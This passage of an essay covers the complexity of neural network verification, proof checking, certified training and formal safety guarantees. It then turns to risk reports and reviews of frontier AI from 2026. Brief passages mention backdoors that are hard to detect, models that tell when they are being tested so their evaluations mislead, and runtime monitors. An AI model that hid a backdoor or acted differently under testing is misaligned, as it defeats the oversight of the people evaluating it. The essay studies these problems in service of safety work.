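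The effect of a tolerance δ depends on which constraints it loosens. If the formula describes the whole network as one function, only the output condition changes. If it has a separate equation for every neuron, each neuron may be off by δ, and later layers can amplify the errors. With δ = 0.001, a following weight of 1,000 turns an error of δ in one neuron into a change of 1 in the output. The answer "unsafe after loosening" is then weak evidence about the actual network unless δ is much smaller.

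### Margins smaller than the tolerance

The largest value of σ(2x) − σ(x) is about 0.1501, so the claim that it stays below 0.16 is true with a margin of almost 0.01. With δ = 0.04, the loosened threshold is 0.12. The output can reach that, so both answers are correct and the procedure may return either. With δ = 0.005, the threshold is 0.155, which the output can't reach, so the procedure has to return "safe".

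Reducing δ therefore settles every claim that holds with some positive margin, but not exact ties such as σ(x) + σ(−x) ≤ 1, because "unsafe after loosening" remains a permitted answer for every δ.

Gao and colleagues argue that a system which becomes unsafe under a tiny disturbance can hardly count as safe. This is convincing if δ stands for something physical, such as sensor noise or a safety distance, but less so if the program loosened equations inside the network, which the real network never violates by δ. A user can often check whether a counterexample is real by running the network on the input the program found. It is real if the network's output is clearly past the original threshold.

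### Approximating the range of outputs

A tolerance doesn't make ReLU networks easier to verify in the worst case. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses a Lipschitz constant K to compute lower and upper bounds on a network's output. For the tent-shaped network, adding up the weights gives K = 3. The outputs at x = 0 and x = 2 are 0, and lines of slope 3 rising from these points toward each other meet at a height of 3, so N(x) ≤ 3. Evaluating N(1) = 1 and drawing lines from that point as well lowers the bound to 2.

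If the nearest other points the algorithm has evaluated are a distance h from x = 1, the bound there is 1 + h. The bound approaches 1 as h shrinks but never reaches it, so the algorithm stops when the gap between the bound and the largest output found is below a chosen ε. The algorithm can prove N(x) ≤ 1.01 but not N(x) ≤ 1. With several inputs, the search over one input runs inside the search over another, and the running time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

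The bounds are only as reliable as the estimate of K. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates K by multiplying the steepest slope observed so far by a factor above 1. This doesn't require knowing the weights, but a finite number of samples can miss a steep section, and the bound may then be wrong.

Approximating the range is still NP-complete. It is in NP because an input with polynomially many digits again serves as a certificate. It is NP-hard because the output of the 3SAT network described earlier can reach n/2 if the formula is satisfiable, but never exceeds n/2 − 1 if it is unsatisfiable and each clause has three different variables. In the unsatisfiable case, rounding every input to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false, which subtracts 1 from the output. Moving from the rounded inputs back to the original ones can reduce this penalty by at most the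 total distance moved, but it lowers the rest of the output by exactly that distance. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.4 would therefore still have to solve 3SAT.

Larger tolerances don't help either. Håstad's theorem, which Soltanalian used for noisy weights, gives networks in which the gap grows in proportion to the number of clauses.

### Polynomial constraints

Quantifier elimination is too slow for networks with many squaring neurons, so verifiers search for proofs of a restricted form. One way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, like the (ab − 1)² + (b + b − a)² that encoded constraints on uncertain weights.

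Finding such a decomposition means solving a semidefinite program, a generalisation of linear programming in which the unknowns form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software solves these programs to high accuracy in polynomial time.

The same technique gives upper bounds. The earlier network with squaring neurons added up (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over the three edges of a triangle, with inputs between 0 and 1, and its largest output was 2. The semidefinite relaxation rescales the inputs to lie between −1 and 1, then replaces each with a vector of length at most 1. The sum is largest when the three vectors point 120 degrees apart, which gives a bound of 2.25. This proves that the output stays below 2.3 but not that it stays below 2.1, though this is also true. For sums of this kind on any graph, Goemans and Williamson proved in 1995 that the true maximum is at least 87.8% of the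 relaxation's bound.

Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. On a box, every claim that holds with a positive margin can still be proved by using squares of high enough degree, multiplied by the constraints that define the box. But the programs that search for these proofs grow quickly with the degree, and nobody knows in advance which degree will be enough.

Semidefinite programs also work for ReLU, since y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the linear and quadratic constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. Their bounds can be tighter than those from bounding each neuron separately with lines, because the programs include products of different neurons' outputs, but they take much longer to compute.

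### Proofs for an independent checker

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition at least once gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times, and Agate 955 times, partly because of a late bug in its counterexample files. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to trust the verifier when it answers "safe" unless it also outputs a proof.

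For a ReLU network, such a proof lists the splits and shows that each case is impossible. In the question whether the tent-shaped network can reach 1.5, there are two cases:

- b off: x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.5,
- b on: x ≥ 1 and 2 − x ≥ 1.5.

Adding the inequalities in the second case gives 2 ≥ 2.5, which is false. By Farkas' lemma, every linear system without a solution has a combination of its inequalities that gives a contradiction like this, so the proof only has to list the multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that a checker can confirm each case with exact fractions, in time proportional to the length of the system and its multipliers.

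However, the number of cases can be exponential. Safety is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so unless NP = co-NP, no proof format gives every safe network a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Producing proofs also slows the verifier down. Proofs take up memory, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that tools have to switch off some optimisations to produce them. By removing unnecessary steps, the best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%.

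The checker has to be reliable too. The verifier Marabou has a built-in checker that uses floating-point arithmetic, so *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends separate checkers in languages that allow exact calculation and a proof of the checker itself. One such checker is written in the language Imandra, but according to *PICID* (2025), it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks. PICID extends Marabou to write its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read, and over 99% of the proofs passed. *TorchLean* (2026) instead defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean and checks the bounds there.

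Solvers that allow a tolerance can also produce proofs. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes how dReal outputs a logical proof for its answers. The competition's organisers don't yet ask for proofs of safety, but they want to require them in the long term.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training methods bound the network's outputs over all images within ε of each training image and penalise the network if those bounds allow a wrong class. This favours weights that keep the bounds narrow, which leaves the verifier with fewer neurons that could be either active or inactive.

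Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained in this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Network | ε | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
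| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The verifier settled at least 85% of the images for every network, but this ease of verification comes with lower accuracy. The networks trained for the larger ε misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images.

The timeouts also leave it unclear whether the wide or the standard network is more robust at ε = 2/255. The wide network has fewer images proved robust, but if every image that timed out were robust, it would be robust on 74.6% of images and the standard network on 72.6%.

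## Do these results limit safety guarantees for AI systems?

They limit one kind of guarantee. Unless P = NP, no fast method can certify every safe network in the hard families without ever certifying an unsafe one. To get from there to a limit on guarantees for AI systems in general, one needs five premises:

1. Someone can write down what safety means as a precise property of the system.
2. The system belongs to a family that is hard to verify.
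3. The system is one of the hard members of that family.
4. The guarantee has to be exact.
5. Developers cannot build the system so that it is easier to verify.

If all five premises held, nobody could count on certifying the system in a reasonable time. The complexity theorems prove that certain families of problems are hard. They give some support to the premises about hard members and exact guarantees, but they have no bearing on whether anyone can specify safety or whether better design helps.

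### Can anyone write safety down?

Even with a free, instant and exact verifier for language models, a developer couldn't prove that a model never helps anyone make a certain virus, because nobody has a formula for what counts as help. The developer could check whether any prompt makes the model output the virus's genome, but the answer would almost certainly be yes, because a prompt can contain the genome and ask the model to repeat it. Excluding such prompts wouldn't help much, since a prompt could contain the genome backwards. The formula would have to cover only help that the user didn't already have.

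In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous systems should nevertheless have to provide quantitative guarantees. Their proposal combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

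Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is hard to formalise. A measurable substitute may track harm in normal situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the substitute. They suggest starting with narrower properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, holds that the main obstacles are modelling the world and specifying harm. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for certain internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce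 the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A comment published with the article objects that this attacks a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, since a synthesiser can check for particular pathogens without simulating a human body. That is a fair reply for known pathogens, but it doesn't cover new ones, which an AI might help to design.

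The difficulty exists even where everything is software. In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, one reader points out that a program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to state, let alone prove, that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact.

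Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. The false certificates for networks run in finite precision are a small example of this problem, because the proofs assumed exact arithmetic but the computers rounded their results.

### Hard families and particular networks

Language models belong to a hard family too, although their inputs are words instead of real numbers. We can show this by encoding 3SAT in a transformer. For a formula with n variables, allow prompts of n words, each "yes" or "no". Let t be 1 if a word is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let pᵢ be 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. The neuron

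ReLU(t + pᵢ − 1)

outputs 1 only at position i, and only if the word there is "yes". An attention head that gives every position the same weight then averages these outputs, so the last position receives each word's truth value divided by n. The next layer can check the clauses, as in the 3SAT network for ReLU. Deciding whether some prompt leads to a forbidden output is therefore NP-hard. (The construction leaves out layer normalisation and needs numbers precise enough to represent 1/n.)

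These hardness results apply to families of models, so they don't imply that any particular language model is hard to verify. For a single model and a single yes-or-no question, the answer is fixed, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. The reasons for thinking that a given large model can't be verified in practice are empirical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and current verifiers already struggle with transformers that have fewer than 100,000 parameters.

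Soltanalian's theorem about random noise gives some support to the premise about hard members, although an adversary still chooses the original networks. That caveat matters less if the certifier has reason to distrust whoever made the network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, and a certifier who has to allow for that can't dismiss the worst case as contrived.

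### Does the guarantee have to be exact?

A tolerance doesn't remove the worst-case hardness for ReLU networks, but an incomplete verifier can be both fast and sound. Its only error is to refuse some safe networks. This is usually the right error for a certifier to make, since the developer loses time or accuracy but a refusal puts nobody at risk, unless the uncertified system would have replaced something more dangerous. A verifier that refuses everything is also fast and sound, so a verifier's value depends on how many useful systems it passes, and the complexity class doesn't determine that number.

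Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, find a related trade-off that does not depend on running time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if it is assumed to be safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can be all three. These definitions are strict, though. A system that declines to answer some questions can still be safe, but it does not count as an AGI.

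Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on the probability of harm as well as proofs that it cannot happen. The simplest bounds come from testing. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, so its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That conclusion has only 63% confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would need to cover about three million miles without a failure.

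Such a bound also assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to sharing the road with them. An attacker violates the assumption completely by looking for inputs on which the system fails.

A proof that relies on a world model is uncertain because the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 99% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 10,000. When the bound is that low, a faster or more exact verifier adds almost nothing, and effort is better spent on improving the model.

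### What ∃R adds for a certifier

The safety question is co-NP-complete with ReLU neurons and ∀R-complete with squaring neurons. The difference matters little to a certifier who wants a proof of safety. Some safe ReLU networks have no short proof unless NP = co-NP, and the same is true of networks with squaring neurons unless NP equals both co-NP and ∃R. Most researchers doubt these equalities.

The difference is on the unsafe side. An unsafe ReLU network always has a short counterexample. Compare the polynomial network

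N(x) = (x² − 2)², for x between 1 and 2,

which needs two layers of squaring neurons, and the claim that N(x) > 0. The claim is false, but only at √2. A critic who tries x = 1.41421356 gets about 4.5·10⁻¹⁷, which is still positive.

In this case the critic can name √2. For larger polynomial networks, the counterexample may be a list of numbers with no known short description. The developer of a safe network and the critic of an unsafe one could then both be right but lack a short proof. With ReLU networks, only the developer can have this problem.

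On a digital computer this difference mostly disappears, because every possible input is short. The choice of method still matters, because unless NP = ∃R, no efficient translation turns the exact question about polynomial networks into a SAT or mixed-integer problem. A certifier should therefore either verify the finite-precision program or accept a tolerance. ∃R is more relevant to analog chips, where the uncertain weights are physical quantities rather than stored digits, but even there noise would destroy an exact tie like the one at √2.

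### Proofs that are easy to check

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Finding a proof means searching an exponentially large space, but checking one is easy. They mention a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the proof's length. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust search for the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people would need to understand only the checker, not the system or the proof.

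This is right, and the hardness results don't contradict it. But a checker that runs in time linear in the length of the proof is fast only if the proof is short. A more capable AI may find a short proof sooner, but only if one exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find and exploit. They derive this from Gödel's completeness theorem and the fact that computers have finitely many states. Their argument holds if proofs can have any length. For the digit classifier, a list of all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images with their outputs would count as a proof. But every proof of a true property may be too long to write down, so the lack of a usable proof doesn't show that a system has a flaw.

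Their plan avoids much of this problem because they expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. To them, the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead discover algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with a proof attached, and the hardware would run only code that has such a proof. Splitting the code into parts also makes proofs easier to find. Finding two separate proofs of 50 binary digits each means searching about 2·10¹⁵ candidates, compared with about 10³⁰ for a single proof of 100 digits.

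Omohundro made the same point in reply to Dickson, arguing that although the halting problem shows that no method can verify all software, designers only have to verify the software they choose to write. The same reasoning applies to the hardness of neural network verification. Whether ordinary code can do the work of a large language model is a separate question. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but thinks that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, and that verified software is no substitute for other work on AI safety.

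Less drastic changes can also help. Apart from training a network to be easier to verify, developers can put a guard after it. If z is the network's output, then

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

lies between 0 and 1 whatever the network computes. This takes one line to prove, even for a network with a trillion parameters. Without the guard, deciding whether a ReLU network's output stays between 0 and 1 is co-NP-complete. More generally, a small program can check every output as it appears and replace an unacceptable one with a safe default. This works if one can judge each output on its own and a safe default exists. It does nothing for robustness, which compares outputs on different inputs, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.

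Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car built this way. Monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and if they don't, a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules takes over. The specification applies to the car as a whole, so nobody has to define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like.

AI has since become much better at finding proofs. In the discussion with Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has a version in Lean, goes well beyond that. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help with modelling the world or specifying harm. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and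 find cases where two candidates disagree. Progress in mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, because a mathematical problem is already specified.

### What developers rely on in late 2026

The safety arguments for leading models don't depend on proofs about their networks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection. Researchers keep models in isolated environments,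 the company tests and monitors them during internal use, and it adds safeguards against misuse after release.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more explicit structure. Its section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) makes eight main claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". An exact verifier couldn't check these claims, because none is a statement about all inputs to a defined function. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low".

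The claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four arguments, each of which alone concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and tests of their alignment. Combining weak arguments into a strong one is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues give an engineering example in which two independent components that each fail with probability 1/n both fail with probability 1/n². But if models can tell when they are being tested, the experience with earlier models and the tests of current ones could mislead for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

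METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

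In November, METR published a second review, for which it had much more access to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was low for the models of mid-July, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
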